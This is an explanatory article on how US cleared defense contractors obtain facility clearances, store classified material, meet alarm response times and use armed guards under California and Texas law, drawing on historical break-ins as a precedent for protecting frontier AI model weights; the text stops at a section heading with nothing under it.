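# Cleared defense contractor facilities as a security precedent for AI developers

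## What is a facility clearance?

A facility clearance is a decision by the United States government that an organization is eligible for access to classified information, up to a stated level of secrecy. Weapons manufacturers, software firms and universities hold facility clearances because some of their government work requires them. Despite the name, the clearance applies to the organization, and the government assesses the building separately, if at all.

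The latest official count is more than 12,500 cleared facilities. It appears in *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO took the figure from an undated agency overview. The count covers only facilities under the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that runs most of the system, so the national total is presumably somewhat higher.

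People who work on AI security are interested in this system because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face a similar problem. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware without paying for the training or being subject to the developer's controls on its use. Frontier developers therefore hold something that a foreign intelligence service might go to great lengths to steal, as defense contractors have for decades. However, contractors protect information that the government has classified, while weights are a company's own product. Whether the government could classify weights is a separate legal question.

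### Classified information and the program for companies

Information becomes classified when an official with written authority decides that its disclosure would harm national security, and marks it accordingly. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the online text of the federal rules for contractors, defines three levels by the harm to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. At every level the official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

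Only government officials can make the initial decision to classify information. A contractor's employees apply existing classifications to new documents. For example, an engineer who restates a Secret performance figure in a new report must carry over the Secret marking. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers information on nuclear weapons and materials, known as Restricted Data.

Until 1993, federal agencies ran separate security programs for their contractors. Executive Order 12829 replaced these with the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which requires companies to protect classified information to a standard equivalent to the executive branch's own. Two parts of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) implement the order. Part 2004 covers how agencies run the program, and Part 117 sets the rules for companies. People in the trade still call Part 117 by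 its older name, the operating manual or NISPOM. The Department of Defense, which many recent documents call the Department of War, published Part 117 in December 2020.

Part 117 applies to companies that the U.S. or a foreign government has given access to classified information. It protects classified information that a contractor receives from officials or develops itself. The program does not cover a company that has valuable secrets of its own but does no classified government work.

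Five cognizant security agencies each oversee security at the companies in their field: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Most companies deal only with the Department of Defense, through DCSA. According to GAO, DCSA also does this work for 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees policy for the whole program.

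The Department of Homeland Security can share classified information with companies under a program for critical infrastructure, but the eligibility a company gains this way does not count as a facility clearance.

### One company's route to a clearance

Larkfield Sensors, an invented company, has sixty employees in Ohio and makes good sonar software. A shipbuilder with a contract classified Secret wants Larkfield to write some of the signal processing software. Larkfield has never done classified work. A Dutch investment fund owns 15 percent of it and has the right to a board seat.

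Larkfield cannot apply for its own clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the section of eCFR Part 117 on clearing companies, requires a sponsor, which can be a government contracting office or a company that already holds a clearance. The shipbuilder is Larkfield's sponsor, and it may start the process as early as the bidding stage. It has to show that Larkfield needs classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement, and its own clearance must be at least as high as Larkfield's.

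Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to submit its papers, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. They include:

- the company's founding documents and a chart of who owns and controls it;
- DD Form 441, the security agreement between the company and the government;
- Standard Form 328, on which the company declares its foreign interests;
- a list of key managers.

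Sponsorship is difficult for newcomers because a company may need to see classified requirements before it can win the contract that would justify a clearance. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is testing a way around this. Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a 36-month pilot called CLASS ACT that opened on September 24, 2026. Selected companies can get sponsorship for a Top Secret clearance before they have any specific classified contract. The first round seeks only sensors and "effectors" for use against unmanned craft at sea, from companies with at least $10 million in equity financing.

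DCSA still makes the decision. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, claimed a five- to sixfold cut in startups' wait for a clearance, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026). The article gives no starting wait time against which to judge the claim.

DCSA then looks at Larkfield itself. The company must be organized under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business. It also needs enough cleared employees to run a security program. DCSA has broad discretion to refuse a company that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Larkfield easily meets most of these requirements, but DCSA takes longer to review the Dutch fund.

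#### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence when a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a section of Part 2004, this is true even if the foreign interest has not used that power. It could exercise the power by influencing the choice of a single board member.

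The agency weighs the size and source of the foreign stake, any ownership by a foreign government, any record of espionage against American targets, and the sensitivity of the information at issue. If it finds Larkfield is under foreign influence, the company is ineligible for a clearance until it and the agency agree on a remedy and the company has put it in place. If the influence comes from ownership, the remedy depends on how much power the foreign shareholder has.

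| Position of the foreign owner | Remedy the agency may accept | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies that the owner will have no access to classified information and no post with influence over classified work |
| A right to a board seat, but no effective control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
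| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board; access to Top Secret and certain other sensitive information requires a further national-interest finding |
| Effective ownership or control | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares, and the company's access has no added limits |

Larkfield falls in the second row. It has to find an American director with no earlier ties to the company or the fund, and DCSA will meet the company's new oversight body at least once a year.

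Foreign ownership is a simpler problem than other sources of foreign influence, which can include loans, customers and ordinary commercial contracts. Remedies for these include cutting foreign income or ending an agreement. Companies report any agreements with foreign persons on Standard Form 328. In ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), an industry member complains that answering this question takes companies months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial deals. The burden is presumably greatest for companies that sell worldwide.

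On May 7, 2026, the Pentagon proposed a rule that would widen these checks by requiring many contractors with only unclassified work to disclose their owners and foreign ties to DCSA, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026).

#### The company's officers

Larkfield must also fill three posts described in eCFR's *Procedures*, another section of Part 117. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility and is accountable for its security, and cannot delegate that accountability. The facility security officer directs the daily measures that protect classified information. The insider threat program senior official runs the program to identify employees who might misuse their access.

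In a small company, one person can hold more than one of these posts. Larkfield's chief executive becomes the senior management official, and her head of operations takes the other two posts. Both must be US citizens, barring exceptional cases, and must pass a government investigation and obtain a personal clearance at the same level as the company's.

DCSA may require other directors and major owners to obtain clearances too, or it may let the board exclude them from classified information by formal resolution. The board will probably exclude the Dutch fund's director. The engineers who will do the sonar work need their own clearances, which DCSA can process at the same time as the company's. An engineer may not see anything classified until DCSA has approved both clearances.

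A clearance has no fixed term, but it depends on a continuing need. If Larkfield no longer has classified work, DCSA can end the clearance, and the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. While the clearance lasts, Larkfield inspects itself at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies the result in writing. DCSA also conducts reviews, sometimes without notice.

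Pentagon guidance sets a general baseline of one of those reviews every 12 or 18 months, but how often they happen is less certain. GAO found that DCSA carried out over 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025, or one per facility about every 2.7 years if spread evenly over 12,500 facilities. The agency had 479 people for its whole industrial security mission that year. It recorded 815 security violations and more than 1,000 weaknesses that companies had yet to fix.

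### Approval to store material on site

Larkfield now has its clearance. Its engineers can read Secret documents at the shipyard, but they cannot bring any back to Ohio, because eligibility for access and approval to store are separate decisions. Under the eCFR, a company may store classified material only if it has a favorable eligibility decision and its security agency has approved its means of safeguarding the material.

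Some companies never seek the second approval. DCSA calls a cleared facility "non-possessing" if it neither keeps classified material nor processes it on computers at its own site. The number of cleared facilities is therefore higher than the number that have classified material on site.

The Secure Space Network, a new government program, gives suppliers access to accredited secure rooms around the country. But a company that uses one still needs its own facility clearance to perform a classified contract, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out.

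If Larkfield does want to keep Secret files in Ohio, it can use a government-approved safe. For bulky material or equipment, it may need an open storage area, a room built and approved for keeping classified material outside a safe. According to ISOO's minutes of the March 2026 meeting, an industry member said that contractors have been able since January to approve their own open storage areas by following DCSA's procedures. This changes who approves the room, but Part 117, as written, still requires a company to get the agency's approval of its safeguarding capability before it stores any classified material.

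Before Larkfield can process Secret data on its own computers, DCSA must separately assess and authorize the system. An official at the same meeting said this took 64 days on average. For protecting model weights, this step matters as much as the room, because weights are files on computers.

Storage is also the point at which physical protection begins to matter, including the rules on how quickly someone must answer an alarm.

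### Four parts of armed protection

None of the conditions for eligibility requires a guard, so Larkfield has reached this point without hiring one. Part 117's definition of security-in-depth includes guard patrols as one example of a layer of protection, alongside fences, cameras and visitor controls. An agency that judges these layers sufficient may relax some other requirement.

"Armed protection" is a loose phrase, and it covers four things that a site can have or lack independently:

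- **Guards on site.** Are there people at the facility whose job is to protect it, at what hours, and how many?
- **Weapons.** Do those guards carry firearms, and of what kind?
- **Legal powers.** Does the law let them arrest people or use force beyond what any private citizen may do?
- **Reinforcements.** Who comes when the guards, or an alarm, call for help, in what strength and how soon?

A company can hire armed guards without changing the guards' legal powers. Another company may have no guards but be across the road from a large police station. If Larkfield relies on an alarm and the city police at night, it arguably has the fourth part but none of the other three.

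## What must happen when an alarm sounds at a cleared facility?

When an alarm sounds at night in a room that holds classified material, someone must investigate. Federal rules restrict who may go and set a time limit for arriving, usually 5, 15 or 30 minutes. They contain much less about what that person should be able to do if they meet an intruder.

Most of the rules are in two sections of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* covers alarm systems at contractors' sites, including who monitors them and who responds. The time limits come from *§ 2001.43 Storage* and are the same for contractors and government agencies.

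### Which rooms need an alarm

Larkfield may not need an alarm. If it keeps its Secret files in a government-approved safe, nobody has to check the safe between closing time and morning. The requirements are stricter for open storage areas and for Top Secret material.

| Material and where the company keeps it | Further protection required |
|---|---|
| Top Secret, approved safe | One of three: an inspection every two hours; an alarm with a response within 15 minutes; or security-in-depth plus a lock that meets a federal specification |
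| Top Secret, open storage area with security-in-depth | An alarm with a response within 15 minutes |
| Top Secret, open storage area without security-in-depth | An alarm with a response within 5 minutes |
| Secret, approved safe or vault | None |
| Secret, open storage area | Security-in-depth, plus either an inspection every four hours or an alarm with a response within 30 minutes |
| Confidential | None |

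In an inspection, an employee with at least a Secret clearance checks the safe or room. Inspections are a weak substitute for an alarm because an intruder who arrives just after one has almost two hours until the next if the material is Top Secret, or almost four if it is Secret. A company with Top Secret material in an open storage area must install an alarm and cannot choose inspections instead.

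Responders to an alarm in a Top Secret open storage area have 5 minutes to arrive, or 15 if the facility has security-in-depth. Five minutes leaves little time to drive to the site, so a company without security-in-depth would probably need responders on the premises or next door, which is the closest the storage rules come to requiring guards.

The room does not have to be a strongroom. *Safeguarding*, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that includes the storage section, requires the walls, floor and ceiling to be permanent and attached to each other. The entrance door can be wooden if it is solid and has an approved combination lock. Windows within 18 feet of the ground need protection against forced entry, but the protection need not be stronger than the surrounding wall. The construction rules set no minimum time for which the room must resist someone with tools, but they do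 require that a break-in leave visible evidence, which helps a guard judge from outside whether one has happened.

The alarm system must have magnetic contacts on doors and accessible windows, and motion detectors along an intruder's likely path to the classified material. Installers may not put sensors on the approved safes. The line to the monitoring station must have electronic supervision to reveal tampering. If it doesn't, the alarm must have two independent ways to send its signal. The contractor can run the station or use a commercial one, and staff with Secret clearances watch the alarms there.

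### How strict the time limit is

Response time runs from when the alarm registers to when the responders arrive, even if they have not yet entered the room or found anyone.

Responders also have to be on time only 80 percent of the time. If Larkfield has ten alarms in a year, two of the responses can be late. The Code of Federal Regulations doesn't limit how late those two can be or specify the period over which the 80 percent is measured. DCSA could presumably calculate the percentage from the facility's alarm records, which must go back 12 months and show when each alarm came in, when someone left for the site and when they arrived.

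Eighty percent seems a reasonable measure of an alarm company's service, but it offers less assurance about any particular night. A patient intruder might choose a night when snow or traffic is likely to delay the guards.

DCSA can also relax the Top Secret requirement. If distance or traffic legitimately prevents responders from meeting it, the agency may authorize up to 30 minutes and record this on the alarm's paperwork. The wording covers both Top Secret limits, so a site that should have a 5-minute response could in principle be allowed 30 minutes, the same as for Secret.

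There are two more general ways around the requirement. A company can apply for a waiver under Part 117. According to the eCFR, it must explain why compliance is impractical or unreasonable, offer alternative measures and propose an end date. Agency heads can also adopt their own alternative measures for operational reasons, as long as these still reasonably deter and detect loss or disclosure. If a room's approval involved a waiver, a second agency can require extra precautions before using it, whereas agencies normally have to accept a room that another agency has approved at the same level.

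### Who may respond

The responders can be the company's own guards, guards from the monitoring station, a subcontracted guard service or the local police. DCSA can also approve cleared employees who can arrive in time. Whether guards need clearances depends on who runs the monitoring station and whether the guards can get into the building.

A contractor with its own alarm station must have enough trained guards with Secret clearances available to send someone to each alarm immediately whenever the system is on. A commercial station also needs enough trained guards, but they need clearances only if they have keys or permission to enter the building or check the storage area. Subcontracted guards must work under a classified contract with the alarm company or the facility.

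To rely on police to respond to alarms, a company needs DCSA's authorization and the police department's written assurance that its officers can meet the time limit. The company can request police response only where it has no adequate commercial service or timely private response, and where its own guard force would be impractical. The alarm can ring directly at a police station or dispatch center, where the staff need no clearances. When police respond to an alarm, a company representative must also go to the site immediately.

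If the police decline to respond and no guards of any kind are available, DCSA may approve cleared employees as the only responders. At Larkfield, the head of operations could then be the one who drives to the facility when an alarm sounds.

All these responders must find out whether an intrusion has occurred and, "if possible, assist in the apprehension of the individuals involved." The word "assist" suggests that someone else, presumably the police, will make the arrest.

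What they do next depends on what they see:

- If the alarm resets within a reasonable time and there is no visible damage, nobody has to enter the room. Uncleared responders can handle the call.
- If the alarm does not reset and there is damage, a cleared team must come. Uncleared responders stay until it relieves them.

These two provisions don't cover an alarm that keeps sounding without visible damage, or one that resets although someone has broken a window. A separate provision helps in both cases by requiring uncleared guards from commercial stations to wait until a cleared company representative arrives or an hour has passed, whichever comes first. Taken alone, it would let a guard leave a broken-into room after an hour, so the duty to stay presumably prevails when there is damage.

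If no cleared person arrives within the hour, DCSA must receive a report by the end of the next business day. The alarm rules do not require anyone to send a second, larger group of responders in the meantime.

### One night at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has built an open storage area for Secret sonar equipment. It has security-in-depth, and has chosen an alarm monitored by a commercial station instead of inspections every four hours. The station's guards have no clearances or keys.

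- 6:40 p.m. The last cleared engineer locks the room and sets the alarm. She stays nearby until the exit delay has run out. The company keeps a record that she was the one who set it.
- 2:14 a.m. The contact on the storage room door opens and a motion detector picks someone up. An operator at the station logs the time, and the 30 minutes begin.
- 2:17 a.m. The operator sends a guard and telephones the head of operations, who is Larkfield's facility security officer.
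- 2:39 a.m. The guard arrives, 25 minutes after the alarm. He is on time for Secret material. For Top Secret he would have been 10 minutes late with security-in-depth and 20 minutes late without it.
- 2:43 a.m. He finds that someone has forced the loading door. The alarm has not reset, so a cleared team must come. He has no permission to enter the building and waits outside.
- 3:12 a.m. The head of operations arrives. She has a clearance and can go in. Two drives are missing.
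- 3:39 a.m. The guard has now been there for an hour. If nobody with a clearance had come, the station would owe DCSA a report.

Larkfield must start a preliminary inquiry at once. If the inquiry confirms that classified information was lost or compromised, the company must promptly report this to DCSA and send a final report after the investigation. Because the theft may be espionage, Larkfield must also write to the nearest FBI field office, though it can telephone first.

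If the thief left at 2:25, the drives are gone even though everyone met the time limits. The alarm rules do not generally require anyone to call the police that night, although the guard or the operator surely would.

### Guards in the earlier storage rules

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.43 Storage* used to list "continuous protection by cleared guard or duty personnel" as one way to protect Top Secret material in a safe or Secret material in an open storage area. Under that earlier version, cleared guards or duty personnel also carried out the inspections every two or four hours. The response times were the same as today's.

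The current version omits continuous protection and lets any employee with a Secret clearance do the inspections. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Safeguarding* already had the present wording in its official edition of July 1, 2014, so the government had made the change by then.

This was a smaller change than it may appear, because continuous protection was only one of several options and "duty personnel" did not have to be guards. Top Secret open storage already required an alarm. A company can still post a guard outside a Secret storage room, but unless the room has an alarm, someone with a clearance, possibly the same guard, must now also inspect it every four hours.

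Cost may have been a reason for the change. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock takes more than four full-time guards.

Before the revision, the text required an alarm and a 15-minute response for Top Secret material in a vault. The current text still permits storing Top Secret material in vaults but, oddly, lists further protections only for safes and open storage areas.

### Rooms for intelligence material

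Some contractors hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is classified intelligence about or derived from intelligence sources, methods or analysis. The Director of National Intelligence controls access to SCI and sets the procedures for protecting it. Intelligence Community Directive 705 governs the secure rooms for SCI, usually called SCIFs.

Part 117's alarm section sets no separate response time for a SCIF. A company with a SCIF must follow the intelligence community's standards for it. The general storage rules, as written, apply to all Top Secret information, so their 15- and 5-minute limits are at least a baseline for Top Secret intelligence.

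Directive 705 can also affect a company that has no SCIF. Larkfield needs DCSA's approval before it installs any alarm to protect Secret or Top Secret material. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, DCSA can base that approval on the directive and related intelligence standards, on UL 2050 (an alarm standard from the testing company Underwriters Laboratories), or on its own written standards.

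Other kinds of information can have stricter protection too. The head of an agency can strengthen the ordinary rules for a special access program, which restricts particularly sensitive information to a small group. Contracts can impose additional procedures for cryptographic material. The ordinary storage rules do not require armed guards, but an agency could presumably require them by contract for a particular secret.

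### Arms, force and attackers in Part 117

Most of Part 117 concerns ordinary classified work: clearing companies and people, storing material, hosting visitors, hiring subcontractors and securing computers. In the eCFR text, those sections do not require guards to carry firearms, give guards no power of arrest, and have no rule on when guards may use force. The related words appear in other contexts: "arms" in the names of export laws, "weapons" as a subject of a contractor's secrets, and "force" in phrases such as "guard force."

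The same sections require a contractor with its own monitoring station to have guards "sufficient in number" to answer each alarm immediately, but they set no fixed number. At a small site, one guard per shift might be enough.

The rules do not specify an attacker either. A security rule can describe the attackers a site must be able to stop, including their number, weapons and tools, and whether an employee is helping them. Guards can then train against that description, and inspectors can test them. Part 117 focuses more on spies and disloyal employees. It requires companies to teach staff how adversaries recruit insiders, to report suspicious contacts, and to tell the Pentagon about intrusions into classified computers. Companies must also report possible sabotage or terrorism to the FBI, but they are not required to be able to repel it.

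This fits the storage rules' stated purpose, to "deter and detect unauthorized access." A guard who arrives after 25 minutes and finds a forced door has detected the access. Of the four parts of armed protection, the alarm rules mainly cover reinforcements, and only how soon they arrive. If the guard at Larkfield had met the thief at the loading door, the guard's weapon and his right to use it would have depended on his employer and state law.

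## What weapons and legal powers do a contractor's guards have?

A guard at a cleared plant normally has the legal powers of any private person. He can defend himself and others, and he can arrest someone where state law allows private arrests. He can also order people off the premises on behalf of the company, which has the right to exclude them. A state license lets him work as a guard, and he usually needs a further permit to carry a gun on duty.

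State laws differ on whether a guard may shoot at a fleeing thief. Suppose Larkfield opens branches in California and Texas and posts one armed guard at each. At 2:25 a.m., each guard meets an unarmed man at the loading door. The man has broken in and taken a drive of Secret files from the storage room, and he is walking toward a car with it.

### Licenses and firearms

Both states check guards' criminal records and require training. Guards who carry guns at work need more training, including practice on a firing range.

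| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing body | Bureau of Security and Investigative Services | Department of Public Safety |
| Unarmed guard | Guard registration | Noncommissioned security officer license |
| Armed guard | Guard registration and a firearms permit | Security officer commission |

Unlike a police officer's commission, a security officer's commission mainly allows the holder to be armed on duty. In Texas, a company that employs its own armed guards also needs a letter of authority from the state.

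Most armed guards carry handguns. A contractor could not easily give them military weapons, because federal law has barred private buyers from newly made machine guns since 1986. Guards at some nuclear sites have wider federal powers than guards at ordinary cleared contractors.

### Arresting the man with the drive

California's rule on private arrests is section 837 of its Penal Code. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, a private person may arrest someone:

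- for an offense that the person commits or attempts in his presence;
- when the person has committed a felony, even out of his sight;
- when somebody has in fact committed a felony, and he has reasonable cause to believe it was this person.

Guards make arrests under the same rules as ordinary citizens, and the Orange County Sheriff's Department's *Constitutional Policing Update* (2024), a bulletin for deputies, groups the two together when it explains private arrests. The bulletin says the person making the arrest needs only probable cause that someone has committed a felony, but the statute requires that the felony actually happened. A guard who arrests someone because of a reasonable mistake about that has therefore made an unlawful arrest, while a police officer's arrest would normally be lawful despite the same mistake.

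At Larkfield, the man is carrying off stolen property in front of the guard, so the guard can arrest him on the first ground without working out whether the crime is a felony. Under the version of the law in Justia's *2016 California Code* (2016), the guard must then take him to a magistrate or hand him to a peace officer without unnecessary delay. The same section protects peace officers, but not private persons, from lawsuits over certain false arrests, so a guard who arrests the wrong man could cost himself and Larkfield a good deal of money.

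A police officer hired as a guard does not necessarily have police powers on the job. *Advanced Arrest, Search & Seizure*, a 247 Guard Training course, describes a case in which an off-duty officer made an arrest while working as a private guard. The California Supreme Court applied the rules for private persons because he was working as a guard at the time. California has since let some officers keep their police powers when they do guard work in uniform with their department's approval.

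Police may not want guards to make forcible arrests. *Private Persons Arrests*, a Shasta County Sheriff's Office policy for deputies in northern California, recommends discouraging private individuals from using force to arrest anyone. Under the policy, deputies should encourage them to leave the matter to law enforcement unless somebody is in immediate danger.

Texas gives its guard similar powers. Article 14.01 of the state's Code of Criminal Procedure allows anyone to arrest a person who commits a felony, or an offense against the public peace, in their presence or view. Article 18.16 allows anyone with reasonable grounds to believe that property is stolen to seize it and take the suspect to a magistrate or peace officer, so the Texas guard can stop the man even without having seen the break-in.

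### Force to protect people and property

If the man attacks with a crowbar, both states allow deadly force when the guard reasonably believes the man is about to kill or seriously injure the guard or another person, and the force is necessary. Neither guard has this justification against an unarmed man walking away.

In California, the guard can use reasonable force to keep his employer's property, which would probably include blocking the thief's way or grabbing the drive, but he cannot shoot to save it. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the California Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone opening his garage door. The pistol shot a teenage burglar in the face. The court held that a burglary that threatens nobody with death or serious injury does not justify deadly force. If Larkfield's thief breaks free and runs with the drive, the California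 guard can follow him and call the police.

Texas law might allow the guard to fire. Section 9.42 of its Penal Code, as set out in Justia's *Deadly Force to Protect Property* (2023), permits deadly force to protect "land or tangible, movable property" on several conditions. These include that the guard must already be justified in using ordinary force, and must reasonably believe that deadly force is immediately necessary, either to prevent certain crimes or to stop someone, such as Larkfield's thief, from escaping with the property immediately after a burglary, a robbery or a theft at night.

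The last condition is harder to meet. According to FindLaw's *Deadly Force to Protect Property*, the guard must reasonably believe either that he cannot protect or recover the property by any other means, or that using less force would expose him or someone else to a substantial risk of death or serious injury. He might meet the first alternative if he is alone and the man has reached the car, but not if he could tackle the man or radio a colleague to close the gate. A jury could later have to decide whether his belief was reasonable.

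The drive belongs to Larkfield, or perhaps to the government, rather than to the guard, so Section 9.43 applies. It allows a person to use force or deadly force to protect someone else's property if he would be justified in using it to protect his own and meets a further condition (Justia, *Protection of Third Person's Property*, 2025). One way to meet that condition is to reasonably believe that the interference is theft of tangible, movable property (Justia, *Protection of Third Person's Property*, 2019).

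Those words matter for a company whose main asset is information. A drive is tangible and movable. If the intruder leaves Larkfield's drive in place and copies its files onto his own, he takes no object that belongs to the company. He has probably still committed burglary, but it is much less clear that he is "escaping with the property." The Texas guard then has a weaker argument for shooting, although the loss to national security could be just as great.

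In 2025, Spiller introduced *H.B. No. 3553*, a bill to remove the words "during the nighttime" from section 9.42. The change would matter for daytime theft by someone who had not broken in, such as a visitor who steals a drive, but it would make little difference for an intruder because the section already covers burglary at any hour.

Justification under criminal law does not automatically end a lawsuit against a guard. Section 9.06 of the Texas *Penal Code* leaves civil remedies unchanged, but section 83.001 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code gives people whose force was justified immunity from claims for injury or death. The guard would still have to show that the force was justified.

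### What a security clearance adds

A Secret clearance doesn't change a guard's weapons or legal powers. It lets him into the storage room, but if he finds a thief there, his right to detain or shoot the thief is the same as an uncleared guard's.

Larkfield's duty to protect classified information does not appear to give it any special right to use force under Texas law. Section 9.21 of the Penal Code justifies conduct that a person reasonably believes the law requires or authorizes, but when that conduct is force against another person, the ordinary rules on defending people and property apply instead. The section justifies deadly force only if the person reasonably believes that a statute specifically requires it, or if the force occurs in the lawful conduct of war. Part 117 contains no requirement to use deadly force.

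Larkfield can also restrict its guards more than the state does, for example by forbidding them to chase anyone beyond the parking lot or by not arming them. Many companies would probably rather lose a drive and report it than defend a shooting in court, at least if the drive held only Secret material.

### Federal crimes at defense plants

An intruder at a cleared plant risks more than a state burglary charge. Title 18 of the United States Code contains several crimes that could apply:

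- **Sabotage.** Section 2155 covers damage to national-defense material or premises by someone who intends to interfere with the national defense. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if somebody dies.
- **Damage to government property.** Section 1361 includes property that a company is still making for the government. The maximum is ten years if the damage exceeds $1,000.
- **Espionage.** Section 793 covers, among other things, entering a defense plant to obtain defense information with reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The maximum is ten years. Under section 794, passing such information to a foreign government can bring a life sentence and, in some cases, death.

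None of these sections gives a guard the power to arrest or the right to use force. They let the FBI investigate and federal prosecutors bring charges, usually after the intruder has done the damage or left. The guard also cannot easily tell which section applies. A man at the loading door may be a spy or a burglar who wants to sell a used drive, and the espionage charge depends on what he intended or had reason to believe.

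Heavy sentences may deter some people, but they did not deter the peace activists who carried out two well-documented break-ins and were prepared to go to prison.

### General Electric, 1980

On September 9, 1980, eight activists who became known as the Plowshares Eight walked into a General Electric plant in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. The plant made re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry nuclear warheads back through the atmosphere. The fullest account of what the plant's guard did is America's *Carl Kabat of Plowshares Eight* (1981), which relies on an interview with one of the eight, a Catholic priest.

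According to Kabat, the door was open. He and a nun, Anne Montgomery, went in first and talked to the guard while the other six hurried in behind them. The guard saw the six, decided that he could not stop them himself, and turned to the telephone. Montgomery had her hand on the receiver. He moved her hand away and made his call, then went after the group and caught up with Kabat, who knelt to delay him. The guard kept Kabat out of the room where the others were hammering on the warhead cones and pouring blood on papers. When more security police arrived and arrested them, the other seven were standing in a circle, praying.

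The group did not know the layout of the building, but Berrigan, another participant, writes in *Swords Into Plowshares* (1987) that they reached the right room in about two minutes. He also recalls seeing a "Top Secret" stamp on the torn blueprints. If he is right, the group reached Top Secret material in less than half the shortest response time in today's storage rules.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Berrigans face charges over damage to warheads* reported two damaged nose cones, a punctured rubber missile sleeve and an allegation that the group had restrained the guard. The initial charges included assault and false imprisonment. The jury acquitted all eight of every charge involving violence against a person, but convicted them of burglary, criminal mischief and conspiracy.

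The newspaper also expected federal charges, but these apparently did not include sabotage. In *Com. v. Berrigan*, an appeal in the state case, Judge Brosky (1984) discussed section 2155 as a crime with which prosecutors "might have" charged the group. He put the damage at more than $28,000 and noted that nobody was hurt. His court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly limited the activists' evidence. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed that decision four to three and upheld the convictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985).

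During the 1981 trial, police arrested four of the defendants again for going back onto the General Electric site, according to *Plowshares Eight*, a local history society's account. The plant may not have become much harder to enter since their first arrest.

### Rockwell, 1992

The second break-in was at a Rockwell International complex in Seal Beach, California, at about 5 a.m. on Sunday, May 10, 1992. Two men climbed an eight-foot chain-link fence and went in through an unsecured door. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Vandalism to NAVSTAR Global Positioning System Satellite at Rockwell International*, they wore Rockwell shirts and handmade badges that closely resembled real ones, and they carried two large axes, a machete and bolt cutters.

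One man smashed windows to distract the staff. The other, Peter Lumsdaine, broke into a storage room and attacked a $50 million GPS satellite that Rockwell was about to deliver to the military. His lawyer later said he hit it more than 60 times.

A Rockwell spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ax-Wielding Men Damage Rockwell Satellite* that the company's guards caught the men in the storage room. She thought the men had probably been inside for five minutes. According to the Air Force, "Rockwell employees" subdued them, while the Los Angeles Times' *Men Arrested in Space Satellite Hacking Called Peace Activists* (1992) says Seal Beach police arrested them. Both accounts can be true if the guards held the men until the police came, as California's rules on private arrest allow.

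Rockwell first estimated the damage at $50,000 or more and later at $2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge OKs Bail After 2 Agree to Guilty Pleas*. Prosecutors settled on a range of $800,000 to $1.5 million. A defense lawyer had heard that the attack delayed delivery by at least four months.

Police first held the men on suspicion of state crimes, including burglary and felony vandalism. Federal prosecutors then took over, and both men pleaded guilty to destroying property that a company was manufacturing for the government. Lumsdaine was sentenced to 24 months in prison and his companion, Keith Kjoller, to 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Activists Sentenced in Satellite Smashing* (1992) reported that the judge also ordered them to pay $15,000.

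### How much two cases can show

Both break-ins happened before the National Industrial Security Program existed, so they don't show how well its rules work. General Electric and Rockwell were major defense contractors and almost certainly held clearances, but the Rockwell satellite may not have been in a room approved for classified material. Two incidents are also too few to estimate how often people break into cleared facilities.

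The two attacks show how quickly guards may need to respond. Lumsdaine did most of his damage in about five minutes, and the General Electric group needed two minutes to reach its target. Guards or police who arrived 15 minutes after an alarm would have been far too late to prevent either attack, and those who arrived after five minutes would probably have found most of the damage done.

The accounts of the two break-ins also suggest that legal powers were not the main weakness. The Rockwell guards held two men with axes. The General Electric guard faced eight people alone and could hardly have shot unarmed people for walking past him, even with police powers. More guards or a locked door would have helped him more than a power of arrest. The accounts do not mention any guard drawing a gun.

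Military protection did not always keep such activists out either. In a later case, four Plowshares activists cut through the fence of an Air National Guard base in Maryland at about 4 a.m. and hammered on an attack jet. The Los Angeles Times' *Activists Arrested for Vandalizing Aircraft* reports about 60 Plowshares attacks on military equipment since 1980.

However, these activists were unusual intruders because they wanted publicity and accepted arrest, and at General Electric they stayed to pray. Their break-ins show that fairly ordinary people could get into important defense plants, but their capture is weak evidence that guards could have stopped an armed team or a professional thief. A spy copying a drive would have tried to leave before anyone noticed, and the company might never have known there was a break-in to report.

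## When have private defense plants had stronger armed protection?

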